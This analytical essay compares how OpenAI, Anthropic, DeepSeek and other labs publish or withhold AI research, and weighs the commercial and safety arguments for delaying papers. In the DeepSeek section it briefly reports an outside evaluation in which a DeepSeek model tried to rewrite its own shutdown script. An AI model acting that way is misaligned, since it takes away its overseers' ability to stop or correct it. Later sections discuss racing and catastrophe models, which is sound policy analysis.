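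OpenAI disclosed much more about what GPT-4 could do. It reported that the model had scored in about the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, and published results on many other exams and benchmarks. It also explained how it had forecast some of the model's performance from training runs that used at most a thousandth of the computing power. Outsiders could test GPT-4 through the product, but they could not reproduce it or check the forecasting method on the training runs OpenAI described.

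GPT-4 was in a product a few weeks before OpenAI published its report on the model. On the day the report appeared, Microsoft confirmed that its Bing chatbot, which had opened to some users in February, was already running on GPT-4. OpenAI set no date for releasing the details missing from the report. It said only that it planned to show more to some third parties, who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. In the terms used here, OpenAI partially disclosed the model and withheld the method.

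It is not publicly known who decides whether OpenAI can publish a research paper. For model releases, OpenAI (2025) described two bodies in an update on its voluntary commitments, written for the Paris AI summit. A Safety Advisory Group of staff from several departments makes recommendations to the leadership, and a board committee can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved. OpenAI did not list approving research papers among either body's roles. The committee could approve a model's release without requiring the company to publish how it was made.

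OpenAI now issues system cards with its main models, which are its own reports on safety tests and known faults. In them OpenAI can describe a model's behavior candidly and at length, but they aren't meant to let anyone rebuild the model. OpenAI disclosed more in August 2025, when it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, and described their architecture in some detail, though not their training data.

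In 2026 OpenAI also disclosed more about its internal safety decisions. On 18 November it described how it manages risk from training to deployment and revealed that it had paused the training of an internal model to meet its safety standards, according to an article in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). This is useful, and few companies would have volunteered it in 2023, but it includes nothing that other researchers can replicate.

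### Anthropic

Anthropic has the plainest written position of the American companies. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the company generally doesn't publish its capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". This research makes AI systems better at tasks in general, for example by making language models more efficient. Anthropic's two other research areas are "alignment capabilities", which develops new ways of training models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and "alignment science", which tests whether those methods work and studies what goes on inside a model. The document's wording was unchanged at the end of July 2026.

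"Generally" allows exceptions, and there is no time limit, so a capabilities result can stay private for good. It's not publicly clear who sorts projects into the three areas. The sorting matters because a training method can belong to two of them at once. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, which makes the model less likely to produce abuse and also makes it a much better product. Anthropic acknowledged that people in AI safety often debate whether RLHF was really safety research, and sided with those who think it was. Someone sorting more strictly could have put the same work in the unpublished category.

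Anthropic has sometimes published research before releasing the related product. In December 2022 it posted a preprint on Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using a written list of principles. It released its chatbot, Claude, to the public about three months later, in March 2023. Under Google's reported rule, the paper would have come out after the product. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before selling it.

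Anthropic regularly publishes unusually detailed interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network's internal activity represents. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published in May 2024, describes millions of patterns found inside Claude 3 Sonnet, including one that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures. The model had been on sale since March. Much of this research appears on a website the company runs, without journal peer review. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private, so outside researchers cannot reproduce the Sonnet results on the original model. They can try to replicate the results on other models, which became easier in May 2025 when Anthropic released tools for tracing the internal steps of open-weight models.

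This record matches the 2023 statement fairly well. Anthropic's unpublished work is harder to check, because outsiders can't see how many papers the company has held back or whether some would have been harmless. They also can't tell whether Anthropic withheld a paper to avoid speeding up AI or to keep a competitor behind.

### DeepSeek and other Chinese developers

Chinese companies took the lead in open publishing as American ones retreated from it. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, reports that most Chinese labs publish their models' source code and weights and also share methods. In early 2026, the most popular papers on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, came largely from ByteDance, DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba's Qwen team, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*.

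Chinese developers publish some details that American companies rarely disclose. Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* describes how Moonshot AI released Mooncake, the system it uses to serve its models to customers, and how Baidu documented training a model on more than 5,000 of its own chips. In October 2026, *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) singled out Xiaomi, better known for phones, which had published an in-depth technical report on its MiMo-V2.6-Pro model and some of the practice environments used to train it. Xiaomi had also put up a live dashboard of the training runs.

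DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, is the best-known case. In January 2025 it released the weights of its R1 model and a paper, which a journal later reviewed. It was still releasing weights in autumn 2026, when it published V4.1 Flash under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and resell the model almost without conditions. That October it also released DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its models. Brand and Lambert noted that the top labs all have efficient internal software like this, and that DeepSeek was the first leading lab they had seen share it.

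DeepSeek nevertheless used DeepInfer in its products before publishing it, and a later release disclosed only part of it. On 2 December 2026 DeepSeek published the version that runs on Huawei's Ascend chips. *DeepSeek再开源，这次又突破了什么？* (崔, 2026), a report for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, says this code had already been handling large numbers of V4.1 Flash users. With inputs averaging 98,400 tokens (pieces of words), the median wait for the first word of an answer was 277 milliseconds. Much of that speed comes from a store of earlier calculations, shared between machines, which covered 97.2% of the input so that the chips didn't have to process it again. But Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at the CCID institute in China, told 崔 that DeepSeek had not fully released this store or the parts that divide the work between machines. Another company can learn a lot from the code but would have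 to build the missing parts before it could hope to match the figures.

Other Chinese developers have been less consistent. In spring 2026, ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* reported that Alibaba had just launched two Qwen models only as hosted services and that Z.ai was keeping GLM-5-Turbo closed. Tencent's flagship models and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 were also closed. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* had earlier described Baidu as a formerly closed company that had started releasing weights. ChinaTalk said the companies were closing models because "teams training Chinese AI models need to make money" and had received far less from investors than their American rivals had.

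By August that forecast looked too pessimistic. Lv reported that on 13 August DeepSeek released the official version of V4 Pro, and Alibaba released the weights of a model from its flagship Max range for the first time. On 4 December Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B. It has 35 billion parameters, compared with 2.4 trillion for the Max model, so its release gives little indication of what Alibaba will do with its largest Qwen4 models.

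On 3 December, DeepSeek introduced a risk policy that requires one approval before it offers a model online and another before people can download it, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). DeepSeek can put safety filters around a model on its own servers, but the downloaded weights don't include those filters. In an outside evaluation about a week before the policy came out, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without such filters and 12% with them.

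DeepSeek will compare each new model with the best existing ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. If the model is weaker than the strongest downloadable model in an area, the standard procedure applies. If it matches or beats that model, DeepSeek must reduce the risks, test it without filters and get approval from an ethics committee. DeepSeek must also document a sufficient safety margin below its "red lines" for a model that equals the leading closed systems in any area, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). Since DeepSeek's best models compete to be the strongest downloadable models, the committee will probably have to consider most of its flagships.

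The committee has at least seven members. According to Yicai's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), they come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and DeepSeek may invite outside experts. If a model falls short, 刘 explains, the company will postpone the open release and adjust the model. The published accounts give no limit on the delay, so DeepSeek could sell access to a model for months or years while keeping the weights private. The policy covers weights, not papers, so DeepSeek could still publish a technical report on a model that nobody can download. It has promised to explain with each future release which risks it assessed and why it chose to publish, but ChinaTechNews notes that it has not committed to releasing the full safety analyses of its most capable models.

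The Chinese government may also gain influence over which models companies share abroad. In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed that companies get official approval before sharing frontier AI models abroad. Brand and Lambert thought people had overreacted, because the draft provides for automatic approval of open-source technology, but they accepted that officials could later use such a system to tighten control.

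The table compares the developers by type of evidence. "Reported" covers claims by unnamed insiders and journalists' accounts of company practice.

| Developer | Written policy | Reported policy | Observed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | No public rule for papers in general. Six mathematics papers had a second group of reviewers and labels on AI-drafted text | Stricter review at FAIR since 2025 and pressure to serve products; length of delay unknown. Six unnamed people, through The Decoder | SAM 3 with paper, code and weights; Muse Spark proprietary at launch; Muse Glimmer's weights released |
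| OpenAI | The 2018 charter predicts less publishing on safety and security grounds. A board committee can delay models | No fixed wait for papers reported | GPT-4's architecture, data and training method left out; system cards for main models; two open-weight models in 2025 |
| Anthropic | Generally no publication of capabilities research, with no time limit | No fixed wait for papers reported | Constitutional AI paper out before Claude; frequent safety and interpretability papers; Claude's weights private |
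| DeepSeek | Separate approval for weights, with an ethics committee for stronger models. No deadline in the published accounts | Postponement and adjustment of models that fall short, according to 刘 | Weights under the MIT licence; production code released after use, with some parts missing |
| Other Chinese developers | No common policy. A draft government rule would require approval for sharing frontier models abroad | Commercial pressure to keep flagships closed, according to ChinaTalk | Mixed: closed flagships in spring 2026, Alibaba's first open Max model in August, a detailed Xiaomi report in October |

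## The commercial argument for delay

Google and OpenAI have both given competition as a reason for publishing less. A company that delays a paper on these grounds relies on four premises:

1. Papers help rivals catch up.
2. Reaching the market first is worth money.
3. The secret lasts long enough to matter.
4. The gain exceeds what the company loses by not publishing.

All four have to hold for the same paper. For example, hiding a paper would gain the company very little if a rival could copy the published method within weeks but was about to find it anyway.

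### How rivals use published research

The transformer is the usual example of the first premise, since OpenAI built ChatGPT on a method that Google had published. *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2020) provides evidence on more ordinary papers. It matched 800,000 papers by American companies to the patents that later cited them, using a sample of 3,807 listed manufacturers between 1980 and 2015.

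They took a patent's citation of a paper as a sign that the inventors had used the research. To check this, they compared the citations with a 1994 survey of company lab directors. Companies whose directors rated other firms' findings as important to their projects tended to cite more corporate papers in their patents.

According to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research* (2021), a company's own patents cited its research about as often as rivals' patents did in 1990. By 2015 rivals' patents cited it twice as often. Other companies' patents cited a paper 1.1 times on average if the company's own patents also cited it, and 0.1 times if they did not. A company therefore has the most reason to hide the papers it can use itself.

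Much of this outside use does no harm to the company that published the research. Companies with at least one cited paper received 8.6 citations a year from other companies' patents, but only 3.1 once Arora and colleagues weighted each citation by how much the two companies' markets overlapped. A drug maker loses no sales when a paint manufacturer uses its chemistry research. Outside use is more likely to hurt AI labs, because they sell chatbots and coding tools to the same customers.

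It's less clear that reading a paper is enough. *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) found that companies responded little or not at all to abstract advances in public science, but that hiring people trained at universities did help them innovate. This may not fully apply to AI labs, because a competitor's paper with a method ready to try is much closer to a product than most university science. If it does apply, a rival gains more by hiring the author than by reading the paper.

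A company can also protect itself by publishing on time but leaving out the most useful details. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training software, computing power or dataset sizes behind their models, according to a 2026 Stanford report cited by The Information. If these omissions already stop rivals from copying a model, delaying the rest of the paper adds less protection.

### What a lead is worth

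No AI company seems to have published an estimate of what a month's head start earns. The nearest general evidence comes from stock market valuations. Arora and colleagues found that investors valued a company more highly, relative to its assets, when its own patents cited its research, and less highly when rivals' patents did. They estimated that about 0.63 extra citations from the company's own patents offset one extra citation from a rival's patents.

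This fits their example of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Apple, Microsoft and 3Com profited from inventions there that Xerox failed to sell. But Xerox did sell the laser printer, which was close to its main business, and printer sales paid for the whole centre for a time. Keeping the other inventions secret would have hurt Apple without earning Xerox anything. Google was in a similar position before ChatGPT, with a working chatbot that it chose not to release.

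Leads in AI can also be short. Google's Gemini 3 outperformed every rival model in late 2025 and led OpenAI to declare an internal emergency. In August 2026 Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the testing company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that Google's strongest released model ranked behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs. Hill-Smith thought that having the best model was nearly a matter of survival for OpenAI and Anthropic. He said Google could do very well without it because it also owns the chips, the cloud service and the apps. If he is right, Google, which has the best-documented embargo, depends less on a technical lead than its main competitors do.

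Some of a method's value doesn't depend on secrecy. The imaginary method described earlier, which lets Gemini write long answers with a third less computing power, would save Google the same amount of computing whether or not OpenAI also had it. Secrecy adds only the advantage over competitors, such as being able to undercut their prices. A company that counts the whole saving as the value of its embargo will wait too long to publish.

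### How long a secret lasts

Unpublished methods leave a company mainly through departing staff. Zeki Data, a British firm that uses public information to track AI researchers, looked at where people went after leaving DeepMind in the year to August 2026. According to Nolan, 60% joined three direct competitors, with 25% going to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. In June 2026 OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the transformer paper, had been helping to lead Gemini and presumably knew a great deal that Google had not published.

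People who change jobs normally can't take code or documents with them, but they remember which experiments failed. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) adds that the most sought-after researchers bring judgement about which ideas to pursue and experience of running enormous experiments. Little of this knowledge would have been in a paper, so a single hire can give a competitor more than the embargo was protecting.

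This is why lab employees often tell Albergotti that the research might as well be published, although Hassabis thinks secrecy slows the field. Both could be right, because staff carry findings only to the places that hire them. A method can reach Anthropic and Meta within months while university researchers still know nothing about it. In that case the embargo mostly holds back university researchers, who pose the least commercial threat.

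Other people may also find the result independently, as two other groups did with Meta's ellipsoid theorem. Meta was working on a publicly known problem, which attracts more competitors than an obscure fault in one company's training software would. But the large labs are all trying to make similar models cheaper and more accurate, so they often face the same obstacles.

A rival that rediscovers a method may also keep it secret. The first company would then have no way of knowing that it had lost its exclusivity, and could go on holding back the paper when doing so no longer protected its advantage.

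A simple model shows how quickly these leaks reduce the value of waiting. Suppose that a company is certain to have a method to itself in the first month, and that its exclusivity then survives each further month with probability q. Over an embargo of n months, the expected number of exclusive months is

E(n) = 1 + q + q² + … + qⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − qⁿ) / (1 − q)

The probabilities in the table are invented, because nobody outside the labs has the data to estimate them.

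| Monthly chance that exclusivity survives (q) | Exclusive months, six-month embargo | Twelve-month embargo | Never published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.69 | 7.18 | 10.00 |
| 0.7 | 2.94 | 3.29 | 3.33 |

If a result has a 90% chance each month of staying exclusive, doubling the embargo from six months to twelve adds about two and a half exclusive months on average. If the chance is 70%, it adds only about ten days, and never publishing adds almost nothing beyond that. In either case, other researchers wait an extra six months for the paper.

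Even these figures overstate what the embargo contributes, because rivals need time to turn a paper into working software. If that takes two months, the company would probably have had most of those two months to itself even if it had published immediately. The embargo would then add protection only in months three to eight, which comes to 3.8 exclusive months at 0.9 and 1.4 at 0.7.

Exclusive months before a launch don't bring in any sales either. In the imaginary Gemini case, the team had convincing results on 1 March and Google launched the method on 1 October. If March is month one, the chance that Google still has the method to itself in October is 0.9⁷, or 48%. If the monthly chance of keeping it exclusive is 0.7 instead of 0.9, the result is 8%. Secrecy before launch can still stop a rival from launching first, but a company that takes a long time to ship will often have lost the secret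 by then.

The risk isn't constant. It probably jumps when a senior researcher resigns, and again at launch, when competitors can start probing the product. A company could shorten an embargo after either event, although no such exception appears in the published accounts of Google's six-month rule.

### Why companies publish at all

Companies publish papers even though doing so can help competitors, and economists usually give three reasons why. Publishing attracts scientists who want to be known for their work. It builds a reputation with investors, customers and regulators, who can't easily judge a laboratory from outside. It also helps a company learn from science done elsewhere, because researchers who take part in a field hear about new findings early and can understand them.

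The economist Scott Stern tested the first reason in a 2004 study by asking whether scientists accept lower pay in return for more scientific freedom. He surveyed biologists who were finishing their first postdoctoral jobs and compared the offers each of them had received from different employers. Williams (2015) explains in *Scientific workforce* that this controls for the person's ability. Comparing salaries between people can't settle the question, because the most able scientists tend to get both better pay and more freedom. The main sample had 164 offers to 66 people.

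Freedom to publish could push pay in either direction. In Stern's model the salary is

w = γβ₀ + γ(φβ − α)S

where γ is the scientist's ability, β₀ is the basic output per unit of ability, and S is 1 if the employer encourages open science and 0 if it doesn't. Open science may make the scientist more productive by an amount β, of which the scientist receives a share φ. The scientist also values the freedom itself at α. If α is larger than φβ, employers who allow it can pay less.

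Employers who gave more scientific freedom seemed to pay more across the whole sample. But when Stern compared offers made to the same person, those employers paid less, even when he left out academic jobs. His main measure combined permission to publish, incentives to publish and the chance to continue earlier research, so scientists may have accepted some of the lower pay in return for choosing their own projects. He also assumed that every offer was equally serious. Sixty-six biologists are a small group to generalise from, especially to AI researchers two decades later.

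Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, found much more variety when they surveyed over 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates. Some would not give up publishing for almost any amount of money. But among those most likely to go into industrial research, more than a third would give it up for no extra pay. Candidates from top institutions, and those who rated their own ability highly, wanted more money to give it up. A lab that restricts papers can therefore still fill its posts, but it may lose more of the people it most wants. These surveys asked about jobs with no publishing at all, so researchers should want less extra pay to accept a six-month wait.

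AI salaries have since risen enough that many researchers accept jobs in which they publish less. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, followed 42,000 AI researchers in the United States over two decades. Those who moved permanently from universities to industry wrote 65% fewer papers a year and took out far more patents. Their earnings rose by 63% relative to similar researchers who changed jobs within academia. Employment records can't show whether they published less because of company rules or because their new jobs left them too little time.

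Papers still help people get those jobs. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, compared people whose papers a leading AI conference had accepted with similar people whose papers it had rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology company in the next one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points. An embargoed paper can't help its author in this way. The author's employer may see that as an advantage, because competitors will find it harder to tell which of its staff to poach.

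Arora and colleagues measured how companies balanced these costs and benefits. The average company in their data published about 19 papers a year. Each extra citation from a rival's patent was associated with 0.21 fewer papers, and each extra citation from the company's own patents with 0.33 more. Because a promising field attracts both more papers and more rivals, they used differences in state tax credits for research, which change how much rivals invent but not how promising the field is. Even so, they don't claim to have shown cause and effect.

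They measure research by counting papers, so their data can't distinguish a company that stopped doing research from one that continued the same research in secret. The result is consistent with companies hiding findings from rivals, but it can't show how often this happens.

They also found that a company tended to be worth more when its rivals published more. Each company therefore does best if everyone else publishes and it does not. If every lab withholds its research, they all lose the outside research that made publishing worthwhile, and no lab can fix that by changing only its own policy.

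For a single company, the four premises come down to one comparison. Let v be what an extra exclusive month earns, and c what each month of delay costs in recruitment, reputation and lost feedback. Leaving aside the time that rivals need to use a paper, the k-th month of an embargo is worthwhile only if

v × qᵏ⁻¹ > c

Suppose, again using an invented number, that c is a fifth of v. The company should publish after 16 months if q is 0.9, but after five if q is 0.7. A fixed six-month embargo would be much too short in the first case and slightly too long in the second.

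### Why researchers left DeepMind

DeepMind is the obvious place to check whether publication limits drive researchers away. In the second quarter of 2023, the lab hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, according to Zeki's figures in Nolan. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two. DeepMind made 49% of such hires by major AI labs across Europe, Africa and the Middle East in 2022–23, but its share fell to 18.6% by 2025–26.

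Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, pointed out that this decline coincided with DeepMind's stricter publication rules, and the firm's researchers think the rules may have made the lab less attractive. A few accounts support a direct link. Carlini, who left in March 2025, wrote about his disagreement with DeepMind's leadership over openness. ITdaily reports that an unnamed researcher called being unable to publish "a career killer" and that the limits were the direct reason some people left, though it doesn't say how many.

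Pay is at least as plausible a cause of the departures as publication rules. Three current and two former employees told Nolan that people left because of large cash offers from companies such as Meta and Microsoft, shares in labs that had yet to go public, frustration at falling behind, and low morale. They did not list publication rules. One former engineer complained that people who had joined an AI research lab were suddenly asked to build products for Google. That grievance is related, but letting them publish sooner would not have returned them to research.

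Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026), based on conversations with half a dozen current and former staff, linked low morale to Google's late models. The late models then made morale worse, and one engineer told Nolan about working 60-hour weeks for a long time. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages*, many researchers also resented their limited access to Google's own chips while Google was selling the chips to competitors such as Anthropic.

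Others objected to Google's defence work. More than 580 employees signed a letter against its April 2026 deal with the Pentagon, and a researcher described resigning over it in *Why I left Google DeepMind*. Google said staff regularly move between technology companies.

These causes are hard to separate in the case of the AlphaFold team. Zeki found that 13 of the AlphaFold 2 paper's 29 named authors had left since it came out. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* puts the losses at almost a quarter of the researchers behind AlphaFold, and reports that DeepMind had moved most of the original authors to other projects over the past year, including Gemini, enzyme design, nuclear fusion and genomics. A scientist who left after such a move may have disliked the new project, the publication rules that came with it, or both.

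The places people went suggest that publication limits were not the main reason they left. Anthropic was the most popular destination, although its written policy is generally not to publish capabilities research. Meta, which had reportedly tightened review at its own research group, came second. Someone who cared only about publishing would have had better reason to choose a university. But Anthropic publishes a lot of safety research, so it may still have suited people who worked on that.

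Zeki's hiring ratios also need careful interpretation. Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left in 2025, but its research and engineering staff had been growing by about 152% a year since 2022, compared with 27% at DeepMind. A small, fast-growing company will have many recruits and few leavers whatever its publication policy. Zeki's data come from public information about 20,900 people at ten companies and may miss some staff. DeepMind was still hiring about 12 people for each one who left just after February 2023, when Dean told Google's researchers to hold papers back until products shipped.

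A better test would compare staff affected by the embargo with those who weren't. The reported embargo covered generative AI, and over the past year specialists in language models and related systems made up 19.2% of DeepMind's leavers but only 15.6% of its recruits. The lab's staff shifted toward robotics and machine learning for science. The embargo could explain this pattern by driving people away, but so could money, because rival labs bid hardest for language-model specialists.

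## The safety argument for delay

A company can also hold back a paper because it believes publishing would be dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given this reason for keeping some of their work private. The argument is that a paper may help someone do harm, such as faking voices to commit fraud, and that it may help other developers build more powerful AI sooner, leaving everyone less time to make it safe.

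The arguments about misuse and about the race between labs apply to different papers. A recipe for cloning a voice from ten seconds of speech is useful to fraudsters but hardly matters to the race. Every big lab would want a way to train large language models with half the computing power, but it wouldn't help a fraudster who still couldn't afford the training. The two arguments also justify delays of different lengths. The danger of misuse may pass once a defence is in place, whereas a lab worried about the race may want to keep a method private for as long as its rivals lack it.

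### Whether a paper helps attackers or defenders more

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) proposed a test for the misuse claim. It followed the dispute over GPT-2, in which both sides borrowed ideas from computer security. People who published similar models argued that attackers would build their own anyway and that defenders need to see an attack to prepare for it. The paper examined whether those arguments, which often hold for software flaws, also hold for AI.

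One test for whether to publish research compares how much publication would help attackers and defenders. It gives little help to attackers who would have found the method themselves or who can't use it. It most helps those skilled enough to apply a method but not to discover it. Who these people are depends on what the researchers release. A bare insight mostly helps experts, code helps less skilled people, and trained weights help anyone who couldn't afford the training. The benefit to defenders depends on whether they already knew of the problem, how many more people will work on it after publication, whether a good defence exists, and how much it would cost to put that defence everywhere.

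Researchers often say that another group will soon publish the same result anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this argument because every group could use it to excuse publishing. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make.

Publishing a software flaw is usually justified, since programmers can often write a repair within weeks and send it out automatically. The case for publishing is weaker for locks, which can be harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the system. The case is weaker still for uranium enrichment, because the blueprint for a centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help anyone protect against one.

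Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI misuse was often hard to fix with a technical patch, because many attacks exploit social habits. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The fraud worked because people recognise each other by voice, and no software update can change that. Automatic detectors offer only limited help. When researchers ran fake news articles from a model called Grover through a detector, the articles that got past it were harder to detect. Detecting cloned voices might also require monitoring ordinary phone calls.

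They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research harms security on balance "in a significant fraction of cases". They reasoned from examples and did not estimate the fraction. They considered only security, leaving out benefits such as scientific progress and economic growth, and warned against basing publication rules on security alone. A paper that harms security on balance can still be worth publishing for its other benefits.

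Delaying publication does lasting good only if somebody uses the time to reduce the danger, for instance by repairing a text generator that produces racist abuse, an example close to one Shevlane and Dafoe give. A six-month embargo postpones the harm by six months at most if no defence is possible, and it also delays the defence if defenders need the paper to build one.

Companies can also weaken defenders by keeping their own defences secret. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) classified the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. Zhang mainly blamed academic incentives, since one new way to break a system is enough for a paper, while reviewers expect a defence to withstand many attacks. But Zhang added that companies have little reason to publish the defences they use. A count of published papers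 can't show how many such defences exist.

### Whether openness speeds up the race

The philosopher Nick Bostrom analysed the race claim in detail in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). By openness he mainly meant releasing source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas. He thought openness would probably speed up AI development a little, but he worried more that it would narrow the gap between competitors. If every lab has the same algorithms, labs differ only in their computing power and data, so more of them can keep up with the leader.

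A small lead leaves a developer little time to pause for safety work. Bostrom imagined a team that needs six months to build and test controls after the rest of an advanced AI is working. The team could take that time if it were two years ahead, but if rivals were a few weeks behind, pausing would hand the lead to a less careful developer. The same applies to any safety measure that makes the AI slower or weaker. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that if labs replace their models twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to use each generation for safety work.

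Bostrom also saw benefits in openness. It makes a small group less likely to control advanced AI. In *Clopen AI*, a response to an earlier version of his analysis, Krakovna (2016) called the fear of such control justified. Openness also lets outsiders look for dangers. Bostrom thought developers could fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because they get more objective feedback on capability.

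He added that early openness might do little harm, since the findings would have spread anyway by the time AI became dangerous. That is less reassuring now than it was in 2017, because AI does a growing share of the leading labs' research. In November 2026 Anthropic relied on the race claim when it redacted evidence from an outside assessment of how much AI speeds up research, saying the details could speed up other developers.

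After the release of GPT-4, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about advanced AI, posted as So8res to praise DeepMind for avoiding hype since about 2016. He also praised it for leaving some of its research unpublished, which he suspected it had done. He advised people against working on AI capabilities, but told those who insisted to choose a lab that was likely to keep the results private. He was sad that DeepMind had published Chinchilla, a 2022 study which showed that labs could get better models from the same computing power by training smaller ones on more data. Soares was guessing at DeepMind's motives. He also wanted it to stop capabilities research until people understood far better how to control AI, so his praise did not endorse continuing that research in private.

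### A model in which sharing slows the race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), an economics paper from November 2026, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Soares. In its main example, three labs go through a "takeoff" period that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab uses a constant share of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety, and the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps a valuable business and one also wins a commercial prize, which labs that finish sooner are more likely to win.

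Safety knowledge accumulates with time, so in the main example going slower lowers the total risk. Let V be the reduction in cumulative hazard, a measure of total risk, from one more month of delay. If a single rule set the same research share for every lab to maximise their joint payoff, they would accept the extra month when

V ≥ r

where r is the monthly discount rate, the cost of getting the reward a month later. A lab that chooses for itself accepts the month only when

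V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of labs, κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs could gain. The rate r becomes Nr because a lab counts only its own share of the risk it adds but gets the full benefit of finishing sooner. The other term comes from the contest for the prize. With three labs, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the total is about 8.3% a month, or 33 times what the common rule requires.

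| Three labs in Gan's main example | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Choosing separately, with no reward for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, or full and immediate sharing | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Suppose every lab publishes all its capability findings immediately. The labs then work from the same knowledge and finish together, so working faster no longer improves any lab's odds and the prize term disappears. Nr also falls back to r. One lab's extra research now brings the finish forward by only a third as much, because it moves a shared average, and the lab still counts a third of the added risk. The benefit and the risk are back in proportion, so each lab slows to the coordinated pace without a rule requiring it.

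Bostrom noted an old worry among economists that companies may invest less in research if they can't profit from their own ideas. In Gan's model, that loss of incentive makes sharing safe.

Gan names three ways in which real publication falls short of the ideal. A lab that publishes late gets a head start, private research gives labs a reason to speed up again, and foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, can read the findings too. An embargo creates such a head start. Gan didn't calculate the effect of a head start, but under the model's formula for the contest, finishing six months ahead of two rivals, instead of level with them, raises a lab's chance of winning the prize from 33% to 44%. Holding back one paper for six months would rarely put a lab that far ahead.

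The figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose a 50% research share. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, a common rule lowers that chance by 21 percentage points instead of 69. Labs in the model also can't change their research share over time, and their payoff excludes revenue from customers. That omission matters because AI companies delay papers largely to protect this revenue.

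Gan and Bostrom differ most on who benefits from shared findings. Gan assumes the number of labs stays the same when they start sharing, while Bostrom feared that openness would let more labs join the race. In Gan's main example, adding a fourth lab with its own private research pushes every lab to the maximum research share of 95% and raises the chance of catastrophe to 81%. Full sharing would remove the incentive to race, but partial sharing could bring in the fourth lab and leave the incentive in place. Real labs also have unequal numbers of chips, so one could still pull ahead using the same algorithms. The model is good support for sharing everything at once, but it is little help in deciding whether a lab that already keeps many secrets should publish one more paper.

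A lab can also reveal how far it has got without revealing how. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that could both hold their AI to the pace of safety progress, each knowing that the other will race if it catches them cheating. If new capabilities stay hidden for L months before deployment, a cheat builds a lead of

L × (1 − g)

where full speed is 1 and g is the speed of safety progress. With g at one half and a lag of six months, the cheat gains three months' worth of full-speed progress before its rival notices. At moderate levels of risk, restraint can last only if the lag is short enough. At low risk it fails whatever the lag, and at high enough risk it can survive any lag. Firms can therefore gain by committing to reveal their progress early, for example to an outside evaluator, and they wouldn't have to publish their methods to do it.

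*Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes an AI Futures Project plan in which the United States and China would show each other all their AI research so that they could agree to ban whatever looked dangerous. They would share it as part of an arms-control deal, and a company publishing on its own has no such deal.

### Waiting for a product does not track danger

Google's reported rules delay a paper until a product launches or six months pass. The published accounts don't connect either condition to danger.

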